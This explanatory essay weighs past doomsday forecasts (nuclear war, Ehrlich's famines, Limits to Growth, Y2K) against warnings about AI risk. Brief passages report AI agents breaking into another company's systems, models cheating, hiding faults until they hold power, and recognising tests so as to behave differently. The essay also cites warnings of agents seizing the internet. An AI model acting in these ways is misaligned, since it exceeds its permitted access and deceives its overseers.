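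In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, made the best-known prediction of a nuclear explosion. He wrote in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," and called this a certainty. Critics tend to leave out that he was describing what would happen if the powers reached no agreement to stop nuclear tests, the arms race accelerated and more countries joined it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all tests except those underground, so the condition was only partly met. But the arms race went on, France and China had both tested bombs by the end of 1964, and nuclear weapons have exploded only in tests since 1945, so Snow was at least much too confident.

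In February 1958 the philosopher Bertrand Russell thought humanity had an even chance of existing in 40 years, according to a news report reprinted in the International Socialist Review (1958). In October 1961 he told a rally in London that they would be lucky if any of them were alive in a year. When an interviewer reminded him of this in Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (March 1963), he replied that they had been lucky, and that "the odds are about three to one against survival" to the end of the century. He worried most about an unintended war.

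Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, was gloomier still. On 10 November 1979 he privately told his former student Francis Boyle that "the world is moving ineluctably towards a third world war", that it would be nuclear, and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Boyle published the remarks in Scoop's *2011*. Morgenthau, who was ill and died the following July, set no deadline but feared that Boyle, then 29, might live to see the war.

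### What the critics conclude

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, presents AI as the latest in this series of fears. He says people who had predicted nuclear war moved on to the rise of Japan, then to China and terrorism, and finally to AI. He thinks those who now give a 10% chance of extinction within a decade are more careful than Morgenthau, because they can claim to have been "90 percent right" if humanity is still here in ten years.

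Mueller makes some mistakes about Baldwin, who was not prime minister in 1932 and was talking mainly about bombers, not chemical weapons. A bigger problem is that Mueller approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial arguing that people can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If people restrained nuclear weapons by choice, the warnings may have helped persuade them.

Mueller (2018) had already made a stronger case in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, which explains why the forecasters were wrong instead of only listing their failed predictions. He argues that Soviet leaders had suffered terribly in two world wars and never seriously considered attacking Western Europe. Nuclear weapons also turned out to be expensive, hard to make and of little military use, so few countries wanted them. In 1960 John F. Kennedy predicted that 10, 15 or 20 countries might be able to build them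 by the 1964 presidential election, but by then five had tested one.

Exaggerated fear also does harm. Mueller estimates that the United States spent between $5 trillion and $10 trillion on its nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. He also says that the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its supporters presented as a way to stop a dictator from getting such weapons, killed more people than the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

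This explanation works well for a war that somebody chooses to start. It is less reassuring about the accidental war that Russell feared, because a radar fault could start a war that nobody wanted. AI researchers who worry about loss of control are also mostly describing a disaster that nobody wants. Mueller concedes that nuclear disasters were possible and that a healthy awareness of the danger led to better safety practices.

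James A. Lewis is equally dismissive of AI warnings in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington. He calls the idea that AI threatens human existence "nonsense with no basis in fact" and describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of his examples is weaker than he suggests. A pundit predicted in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and Lewis replies that COVID-19 killed seven million in three years. That is roughly the number of officially reported deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

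But Lewis disagrees with Mueller about nuclear weapons. He considers them the only technology that could cause an existential catastrophe, and thinks that a few decades ago a nuclear war would have killed hundreds of millions of people. He suggests that people learned from this real danger to imagine false ones. His example weakens his own argument, though, because if nuclear war was a real danger and did not happen, a warning can be reasonable even when the disaster never comes.

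### What eighty years without a nuclear war can show

In 2018 Mueller wrote that either we are "the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated". How much luck survival took depends on how large the risk was. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is p each year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 - p)^n. If someone initially considers a given yearly risk and no risk equally likely, the last column of the table shows the probability they should still assign to that risk after 80 years without a catastrophe.

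| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without a catastrophe | Probability still assigned to this risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 48% |
| 1% | 45% | 31% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but only weak evidence against a risk of 1%. At 1% a year, the odds of surviving this long were about even, so survival would not have required extraordinary luck. Yet a yearly risk of 1% would mean a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century, which most people would find intolerable.

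Russell's odds can be converted to yearly risks. An even chance of surviving 40 years implies a risk of about 1.7% a year, and odds of three to one against survival from 1963 to 2000 imply 3.7%. Humanity would have had a 25% chance of surviving 80 years at the lower rate and a 5% chance at the higher one. His 1958 estimate is therefore still fairly compatible with what happened, while his 1963 estimate now looks too high. Snow's certainty and Morgenthau's "ineluctably" fit what happened much less well.

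Mueller's joke about being 90% right makes the serious point that a 10% forecast is very hard to refute, but so is the view that the risk is practically zero. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would still give the 10% forecast a 47% probability after ten years without a nuclear war.

These calculations assume that the risk was the same every year, which it certainly was not. It was probably much higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in 1995. Alan Phillips, a campaigner against nuclear weapons, adds in the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Interview with Alan Phillips on ending launch on warning* that nobody can calculate the odds of a kind of accident that nobody has foreseen. He thinks 40 years without an accidental war suggest, but do not prove, that the probability of one is not high.

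The record is even less informative for AI, because people have not yet lived with a superintelligence. The years without one are no evidence about its risks, just as the centuries before 1945, when nobody had nuclear weapons, are no evidence about the risk of nuclear war.

### Near misses

A count of years without nuclear war leaves out the evidence from near misses. Two of the best-documented near misses began with faulty warnings. In *Dismissing Doomsday*, the historian Gerard DeGroot describes asking students when the world came closest to nuclear war. They usually name a confrontation, such as the Cuban missile crisis or the Yom Kippur War.

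On 9 November 1979, the day before Morgenthau spoke to Boyle, computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and within about six minutes concluded that there was no attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

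On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and reported a false alarm although he was not sure. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

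Russell had described almost exactly this in 1963, when he imagined that a meteor might show up on a radar screen and that someone would press the button. He was right about the false alarms, but both times the people responsible stopped to check or doubted what they saw.

Nina Tannenwald, who replied to Mueller in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, compared relying on such luck to Russian roulette. A sceptic can answer that the safeguards worked. American officers had other instruments to consult, and Petrov's superiors might also have waited for confirmation from ground radar. The disagreement is about how likely each incident was to start a war, and nobody knows the true probability. If there were ten such alarms and each had a 5% chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 60%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it was 99%.

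The incidents show that complicated warning systems fail in ways their designers did not expect, and that a person with time to think can prevent the failure from becoming a disaster. An army that lets AI systems respond to an attack without a human decision would lose that protection.

### Nobody is left to record a correct prediction of extinction

Critics' lists of failed predictions also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to add it. So every past prediction of extinction that people can examine is false, and would be even if such warnings were usually well founded. Researchers call this an observer selection effect.

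The effect can explain the failure of only some nuclear predictions, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Russell's minimum estimate in 1963 was that a war would kill half the people of America and Russia and everyone in Britain and Western Europe, which would leave many people elsewhere to record it. The absence of a nuclear war is therefore evidence against Snow's and Morgenthau's predictions. The effect matters more for AI, because Yudkowsky and Soares predict a catastrophe with no survivors.

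Even then, survival may be some evidence about the danger. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner would not have lived to observe any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, people who have survived for a long time have some reason to think that the danger was small. Philosophers disagree about how much weight this reasoning deserves. Near misses are useful partly because they avoid the problem, since survivors can count them.

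### The calculation that the atmosphere would not ignite

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, worried that it could destroy the world by accident. They feared that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that could heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk this, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

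Three of the physicists set out their reasoning in a 1946 report, although their calculations before the test may have differed in detail. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot region loses it. The region loses energy mainly because its fast-moving electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air.

The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that two nuclei fused whenever they touched and that all the energy from fusion stayed where it was released. Even then, energy losses were greater than gains at every temperature. The two were closest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to use up more than a thousand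 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the bomb in the first test contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

This is about as convincing as such an argument can be, but the physicists still recommended further work because their reasoning was complicated and few experiments supported it. Compton reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million means an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. The 1946 report argues that the fire could not spread but gives no probability.

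Physicists at the same laboratory later got a different calculation badly wrong. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release energy equal to five million tonnes of TNT, but it released the equivalent of fifteen million. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that their model left out a reaction in lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) says that the people who built the nuclear arsenals also missed several crucial details. Scientists could not simulate how far a nuclear war might cool the planet until later.

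When a calculation finds that a risk is tiny, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than its result. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at three in a million, but one in a thousand calculations of this kind contains a serious error, and the true risk in those cases is 1%. The possibility of error then adds ten in a million, more than three times the original figure.

AI does not yet allow a comparable calculation. The physicists knew which quantities to compare and could replace each unknown with its worst possible value. Nobody has an equation that relates an AI system's training to the chance that it will escape control, and scaling laws predict a model's average error but not its aims. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, but no one has measured it.

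The closest equivalent to the nuclear physicists' calculation is the calculation of whether AI research could feed on itself, which also compares a gain with a loss. The physicists still had a margin in their worst case. But published estimates of r, the return to AI research, fall on both sides of 1, so the worst plausible value implies that AI research could feed on itself.

Developers may be able to prove something narrower. For example, they can calculate how many copies of a model a given set of chips could run, and from that the most work the model could do, much as the physicists calculated the hottest the air could get. But this limit holds only while the model can't reach anyone else's chips, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The physicists didn't face this problem, because a bomb can't acquire more plutonium.

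## "The Population Bomb": the failed forecast most often set against AI warnings

Historians still disagree about why the predicted nuclear war did not come, but the reasons a predicted famine did not come are much clearer, partly because the forecaster gave dates and numbers. In May 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist then known mainly for his work on butterflies, published a short paperback called *The Population Bomb*. It declared that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" (Ehrlich, 1968). By 1971 the book had sold more than two million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, and Ehrlich eventually appeared more than 20 times on *The Tonight Show*, a popular American television programme.

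Paul Ehrlich predicted in the first edition that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, as quoted in Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out* (1969). In the 1971 revision he changed this to "the 1970s and 1980s", and expected at least ten million deaths from starvation in each year of the 1970s. He told an interviewer in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would be starving to death within ten years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Didn’t the First Earth Day’s Predictions Come True?*. In a 1974 book, he and his wife Anne predicted a billion starvation deaths by the mid-1980s, the Hoover Institution reports.

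Famines have instead killed about one to two million people a decade, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. Ehrlich predicted at least ten million deaths a year, or 100 million over the 1970s, which is 50 to 100 times as many. Econlib (2014) cites a list by the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda that includes six famines that each killed more than a million people in the 50 years before the book. The worst it lists since then, in North Korea in the 1990s, killed between 600,000 and a million. Some estimates for Bangladesh in 1974 and Cambodia later that decade are higher, but still far below what Ehrlich expected.

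Other measures also moved the opposite way. The figures in the table are approximate.

| Worldwide measure | What Ehrlich expected | Around 1968 | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 people a year | A substantial rise | 13 | 8 |
| Food supply per person per day | Production falling further behind population in poor countries | 2,300 kilocalories | 3,000 kilocalories |
| Children per woman | No sign of a lasting fall in poor countries | 5 | 2.2 |

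The death rate is the fairest test of the forecast because it includes the many small children who die of infections after chronic hunger has weakened them. Famine figures leave these children out.

Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, never accepted that he had been basically wrong. Population Connection, the successor to an organisation he once led, reports that he thought the book's warnings about pandemics, water shortages and climate disasters had held true, and that in some respects he had been too optimistic. Climate change is a serious problem, but the book became famous for its forecasts of famine, which included dates and numbers.

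### "The Limits to Growth"

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. The team used a computer model called World3 to simulate how population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources would affect one another up to 2100. In the standard run, in which nobody changes course, growth continues until resources become scarce, and industry and population collapse during the twenty-first century. In other runs, people limit growth early and avoid the collapse.

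Many people instead remember the book for supposedly predicting that the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. Those dates come from a table showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing and nobody found any more. The same table showed that oil would last 50 years if reserves were five times as large.

The failure of those dates therefore does not refute the standard run, most of which is still in the future. A different weakness of World3 was that it contained no prices and treated better technology mostly as a one-off gain. Recht (2026) complains in *The Doom Franchise* that such simulations lend "illusory objectivity" to fears people already have. The complaint is fair when an assumption determines the result, as it did in the first timeline model for "AI 2027".

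### Why the famines did not come

Ehrlich's fear was reasonable in 1968. China had suffered the deadliest famine in history less than ten years earlier, and India had needed huge shipments of American wheat after its monsoon failed in 1965. But Norman Borlaug, an American agronomist working in Mexico since 1944, had already bred short, sturdy wheat that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. With enough fertiliser and water, it yielded far more than older varieties. India harvested about 12 million tonnes of wheat in 1965 and 20 million in 1970. In *Why Should We Thank Neil Armstrong for Our Daily Bread?*, Fourie quotes Ehrlich's claim that India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980". India had added that many by about 1982, and soon had grain to export.

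Farmers had planted the new wheat before the book came out, so Ehrlich can't claim that his warning prevented the famines he predicted. Borlaug was less confident than people who now cite him against Ehrlich. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, he said that the new crops provided only a breathing space, and that the gains would not last unless population growth slowed.

Noahpinion's *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong* notes that the population growth rate has since more than halved, but this slowdown came too late to explain why the 1970s passed without mass famine. Ehrlich expected the population to double about every 35 years. At that rate, 3.5 billion people in 1968 would become 4.4 billion in 1980, which is almost exactly what happened. His mistake was to underestimate the food supply. Smaller families made a difference later. The same growth rate would have produced about 11 billion people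 by 2026, but there are a little over 8 billion.

Ehrlich knew that families in industrial countries had become smaller, and he explained in the book that children there cost more and were less useful as farm workers. He saw no sign of the same change in poor countries, although birth rates in Taiwan and South Korea were already falling. The early signs of a real change can look just like noise, and he compared people who welcomed such news to someone who sees the temperature rise from five below zero to three below in late December and expects spring.

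Prices also helped, because when a material becomes scarce its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more, and switch to something else. Phone companies replaced copper wires with glass fibre, and food companies replaced tin with aluminium and plastic. The economist Julian Simon concluded that human ingenuity is the only resource that really matters.

### The bet with Julian Simon

Ehrlich had once given England no better than an even chance of lasting until 2000. Simon proposed a more practical bet, that the prices of any raw materials Ehrlich chose would fall after adjusting for inflation. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the total price had risen by 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it had fallen, they would pay him.

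The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, yet all five metals became cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to Bauch's *The Bomb That Never Went Off*. So metal that cost $1,000 in 1980 cost about $424 in 1990, in 1980 dollars.

Simon was right about the mechanism but lucky with his dates. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of shortages and inflation, and a recession soon reduced demand. The price of tin fell sharply in 1985, when the international agreement that had propped it up collapsed. If the two men had made the same bet for every ten-year period since 1900, Ehrlich would have won more than half the time.

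Even if Ehrlich had won the bet, that would not have shown that disaster was coming, because high copper prices lead people to look for substitutes. The harvests of the 1970s are much better evidence against his famine forecast than the bet is.

### The comparison with AI warnings

In the spring of 2023, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old fears about new technology, compared Ehrlich with Yudkowsky in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* The article describes both as fearmongers who associated with scientists, predicted doom with great confidence, and demanded drastic action. It blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and warns that alarm about AI could also do more harm than the danger itself.

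The comparison of credentials works better for Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, than for AI warnings in general. Ehrlich was a butterfly specialist making predictions about agriculture, and the best-qualified people were wheat breeders. Hinton and Bengio, who also warn about AI, helped to invent the methods behind it. That makes them better judges of what AI may be able to do, but not necessarily of how people will respond, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists showed. Scientific honours don't make someone a reliable forecaster either. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, points out that a leading scientific journal called Ehrlich a "visionary" in a tribute that November and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks.

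Pessimists Archive quotes Ehrlich's line "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" alongside Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The remark is gloomy, but it is not a prediction that the children will die, and most of them will not start kindergarten until 2028. Yudkowsky's main claim, that everyone will die if somebody builds a superintelligence by current methods, has no date. Pessimists Archive asks when he would admit that he was wrong. Uneventful years cannot disprove a warning that has no deadline, whereas Ehrlich's forecast could at least be checked by 1980.

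The comparison is most useful for showing the harm that remedies can do. Ehrlich called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and proposed ending aid to India if it did not control its birth rate. Demsas adds that Ehrlich wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments for a coercive sterilisation campaign. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised more than 8 million people, and officials sometimes denied ration cards to people who refused the operation.

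Ehrlich was not solely responsible for India's mass sterilisations. India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and the government that carried out the sterilisations had suspended civil liberties for its own reasons. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, makes the more careful claim that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth "influenced oppressive policies". Those policies were largely unnecessary. In Brazil, where the government never forced people to have fewer children, the average number of children per woman fell from about six in the early 1960s to fewer than two.

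Yudkowsky's proposals were drastic too. In 2023 he wanted governments to track every sale of the chips used for AI, and to be willing to destroy rogue data centres from the air. Such a strike on a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. Pessimists Archive also objects to a much milder proposal, a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, because AI might help to discover drugs that save lives. A pause could delay those drugs, but a government can end it if the fear proves groundless, whereas a surgeon often can't reverse a sterilisation. Ehrlich's example is therefore a better argument against violent or irreversible measures than against pauses and safety tests.

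### Whether AI development meets similar corrections

Population growth was slow and easy to measure. In 1968 it was about 2% a year, so farmers had 35 years to double their output, and governments could count the people who would need feeding. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year, doubling in less than four months. A new law or a change in medical practice usually takes far longer.

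Population growth also set off its own corrections. Higher food prices gave farmers a reason to plant better seed. Parents chose to have fewer children when they expected them to survive and had to pay for their schooling. Neither farmers nor parents had to agree with Ehrlich or even know that a global problem existed.

AI is subject to some corrections of this kind. Customers avoid agents that cheat or mess up their files, which gives developers a reason to fix them, and companies improve their security after a break-in. But like the commercial self-interest that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, these pressures do little about a system that hides its faults until it has power. The incentives also differ, because parents bear much of the burden of another child, while an AI company would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

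The mechanism that made Ehrlich's forecast fail may speed up AI progress. Shortages of chips, electricity and training data are among the main things that could slow AI down, but by Simon's reasoning, the resulting high prices will reward anyone who makes more chips or finds an algorithm that needs fewer of them. Someone who trusts human ingenuity to overcome shortages should therefore hesitate to predict that shortages will stop AI. The same ingenuity could also improve defences, but no price automatically rises to reward that work when a future system becomes harder to control.

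Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, scorns both Ehrlich and AI doomsayers but sees another difference between them. He calls scenarios such as "AI 2027" "design documents, not forecasts", because companies are spending enormous sums to build what the scenarios describe. Nobody was spending money to bring about the famines Ehrlich predicted. The companies' investment makes rapid progress in AI more likely than those famines were, but it does not make catastrophe more likely in the same way. Recht goes too far when he writes that the companies want a machine god that will kill people or keep them as pets. They want AI's abilities, and most of the dispute is about whether they can get them without a catastrophe.

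### Whether AI warnings neglect adaptation

Ehrlich did consider that people might adapt by growing more food, though critics often say he forgot this. He wrote that without population control, programmes to grow more food would provide only "a stay of execution". His mistake was to dismiss them without working out how much the new crops could produce.

AI warnings differ in how much they allow for people's responses. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate already includes the efforts people will probably make. "AI 2027" has one ending in which people respond in time, but Buterin complains that everyone except the leading company stands still, which is close to the complaint against Ehrlich. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that adaptation will fail because the first serious mistake will kill everyone. Ehrlich had reasons too, and their argument depends on the disputed premise that weaker systems will teach developers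 too little.

A better warning would compare how fast the threat and the defences against it are developing. For example, a forecaster could estimate when AI will let a novice make a virus, and compare that date with the time needed to screen orders for DNA, detect an outbreak and produce a vaccine. The warning is probably exaggerated if the defences would be ready first, but if they would be years late, the fact that people usually adapt doesn't refute it. Noahpinion, which is as hard on Ehrlich as anyone, accepts that adaptation prevents catastrophe only "sometimes, though not always".

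Adaptation also takes deliberate work. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues that "the normal operation of industry" was able to solve the problems that *The Limits to Growth* described, but it also reports that most wealthy countries required cleaner technology in the 1970s. Borlaug's wheat reached India only after two decades of research, supported by the Mexican government and an American foundation.

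Anyone who doubted Ehrlich in 1968 could point to that wheat growing in Indian fields. People who expect society to adapt to AI can point to models that cheat less than their rivals and to security flaws that companies have fixed, but not yet to a method that reliably shows what a much more capable system will do.

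## The year 2000 bug and self-replicating nanomachines: two disasters that did not come, for different reasons

Indian farmers had planted Borlaug's wheat before *The Population Bomb* came out, so Ehrlich's warning cannot have caused their harvests. The year 2000 bug, or Y2K, is harder to judge because people acted on the warning and spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Critics of AI warnings sometimes mention Y2K alongside "grey goo", the fear that tiny machines would copy themselves until they had consumed every living thing. Nobody ever built such machines, so there was no disaster to prevent.

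### A fault in the date

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers stored years as two digits to save space. Subtracting one such year from another gives the right answer only if both are in the same century. For a child born in 1995, a program calculates an age of 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999, but 00 − 95 = −95 a year later. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes payroll software at a Berlin opera house that calculated such a child's age as 95 and denied the parents a family subsidy. The same fault had appeared in 1992, when a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was stored as "88".

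Programmers could expand every year to four digits, or keep two digits and add a rule, for instance that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. Adding a rule was cheaper, but this one would stop working in 2020. The New York Review of Books called the repair straightforward in concept but "huge and tedious" in practice, since date fields could be in many obscure places in a program. It was also nearly impossible to determine how many of the world's roughly 50 billion embedded microchips, in medical devices, factories and transport, had the fault.

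Predictions varied widely. The OECD warned in 1998 that significant short-term economic harm was likely, but was unsure how much disruption to expect. According to Archives of IT, the research company Forrester predicted serious failures in essential systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations. Some people expected the end of the world as they knew it and stored water and canned food.

In July 1998, Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, estimated a 5% chance that the year 2000 bug would cause serious national disruption in Britain, a 15% chance of lesser disruption, a 60% chance of damage caused indirectly by business failures abroad, and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. He had also bought a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly because of the bug.

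The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas concedes that the evidence for them is poor.

Hundreds of faults appeared after midnight, and people corrected most of them quickly. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. A botched repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. A more serious failure was discovered later. Software in nine British hospitals had miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth, and more than 150 women received wrong test results. Some who were at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests.

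### Whether the repairs prevented a disaster

Engineers could look for the fault by setting a system's clock forward. When they did, a Swedish nuclear reactor shut down, and the security system at a Chrysler factory would not let anyone in or out. The British army found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. Thomas, who lists these cases, led the accounting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work and is defending repairs he helped to sell, but the failures were real.

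They do not show that the failures would together have caused a disaster. Chrysler's guards could presumably have propped a door open. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% used dates, and about 4% of those, or roughly three controllers, had a fault.

The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent preparing for the bug was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he points out that the countries and organisations that did little fared about as well as those that did a lot. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid the country around the new year, yet Italy had no serious trouble. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin would have had only the most critical systems repaired in advance and the rest fixed if they failed.

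This is the best kind of evidence available, because it compares what happened with and without the repairs. But Italy is a weaker example than it looks. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, compared countries' spending in 1999 after adjusting for how many automated systems they had, which it estimated roughly from the number of telephone lines.

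| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 per telephone line |
|---|---|
| Sweden | $318 |
| United States | $195 |
| Italy | $97 |
| Venezuela | $38 |
| Bulgaria | $2 |

Italy started late and was heavily criticized, but it still spent half as much per line as the United States, so Bulgaria is better evidence for Quiggin's view. The Center found no significant differences in outcome between early and late starters, even though it had good reason to credit the repairs.

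Late starters also got more for their money. In 1996, repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2, and automated tools later reduced this to a few cents. If the price fell from $1.50 to 3 cents, a country that waited could do the same work for a fiftieth of the cost. Sweden spent 159 times as much per line as Bulgaria, so this would explain much of the gap between them, but not all of it. Quiggin replies that if waiting was so cheap, Australia should have waited too. That is a fair criticism of Australia, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to develop the tools and find out which machines were safe.

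Some problems abroad also went unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Robert Bennett, the Senate committee's chairman, said many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about them. People could keep quiet about a broken payroll system, but a national power cut would have been noticed anyway.

Small firms are the strongest part of the sceptical case. In February 1999 more than 90% of American doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized companies had not yet addressed the problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). Three weeks before 1 January 2000, *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) reported on a survey of computer systems in more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges at Cambridge University. None of the faults would have seriously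 affected the university's work, even if ignored until January. If an electronic door lock failed, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour. Anderson concluded that the average small business owner, who was doing nothing about the bug, was acting quite rationally.

Anderson published this before the date, so it was a forecast. But some of the university's most expensive machines, including its magnetic resonance scanners, would have failed without corrections from their manufacturers. Organisations that did nothing still benefited from their suppliers' work. He thought large banks were different, because some of their systems had no workaround and could take years to change.

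Quiggin argues that people could have known all this by the middle of 1999. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to happen that year, which implies almost twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero. But a year without failures is weak evidence about rare events. If the expected number for 1999 had been two, there would have been a 14% chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would have been nearly four. Companies were also making repairs throughout 1999, which may be why no critical system failed that year.

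The evidence suggests that some of the repair work was needed and some was not. Large financial systems used dates constantly, and many would have stopped or produced wrong results without repairs. The fear about embedded chips was mostly mistaken. Experts had projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail, but by late 1999 tests suggested a rate of 0.001%. Much of the checking in small offices achieved little. Nobody can say how bad the damage to banks would have been, because practically every large bank in the richest countries made repairs, leaving nothing to compare them with.

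### Why a successful warning looks like a false one

People should have expected a quiet New Year's Day in 2000 whether the danger was imaginary or it was real and the repairs worked. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the danger was equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that repairs would prevent a real disaster 95% of the time. After a quiet day, the probability that the danger had been real falls only from 50% to 49%. The quiet day is therefore very weak evidence about whether the danger was real. The useful evidence comes from tests in which computer clocks were set forward, faults that the repairs missed, and places that made few repairs.

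Incentives make the problem worse. Quiggin notes that a manager who argued against repairs would have been blamed for any failure, and in the United States the company could have been sued. Spending too much carried almost no risk for a manager, because if nothing went wrong, the repairs could always be given the credit. Afterwards, hardly anyone wanted to know whether the money had been well spent. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars nationally, but its official report was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

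Thomas makes the opposite complaint, that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings about other dangers, such as climate change. Both complaints can be right. An organisation that wants to learn from a warning has to decide in advance what it will measure and, if possible, leave some systems unrepaired for comparison where failure would be harmless.

AI warnings already face this problem. On 12 September 2026, Amodei warned that without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could become able to seize control of the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*). If nothing has happened by September 2027, his supporters can credit the safeguards and his critics can say there was never any danger. To tell who was right, researchers would need to know how close such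 agents had come to this in controlled tests, and what happened at companies that took fewer precautions.

### Why AI is harder to repair than a date field

Y2K was unusually easy to fix because everyone knew the deadline and programmers understood the fault exactly. They could search for it in the code and test a repair by setting a clock forward. The date fields also did not change while people were looking for them, and nobody made money by leaving the fault in place.

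In *Y2K 2.0* (2026), the technologist Anil Dash compares Y2K with the security flaws that AI models can now find in ordinary software. He argues that companies again have to update their systems all at once, but this time they don't know which systems are faulty or when the deadline is. He credits the Y2K repairs with preventing serious disruption and doubts that people can repeat the achievement. Even so, these flaws are in code that people can read and correct, and AI can help find them.

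A fault in an AI model is harder to deal with than the year 2000 bug. If a model has learned to cheat, developers have no line of code to correct. They can retrain it and see whether it cheats less, but they cannot be sure whether they have removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it. Testers also have no equivalent of setting a Swedish reactor's clock forward, because a model told that it controls a power grid may recognise the test and behave differently.

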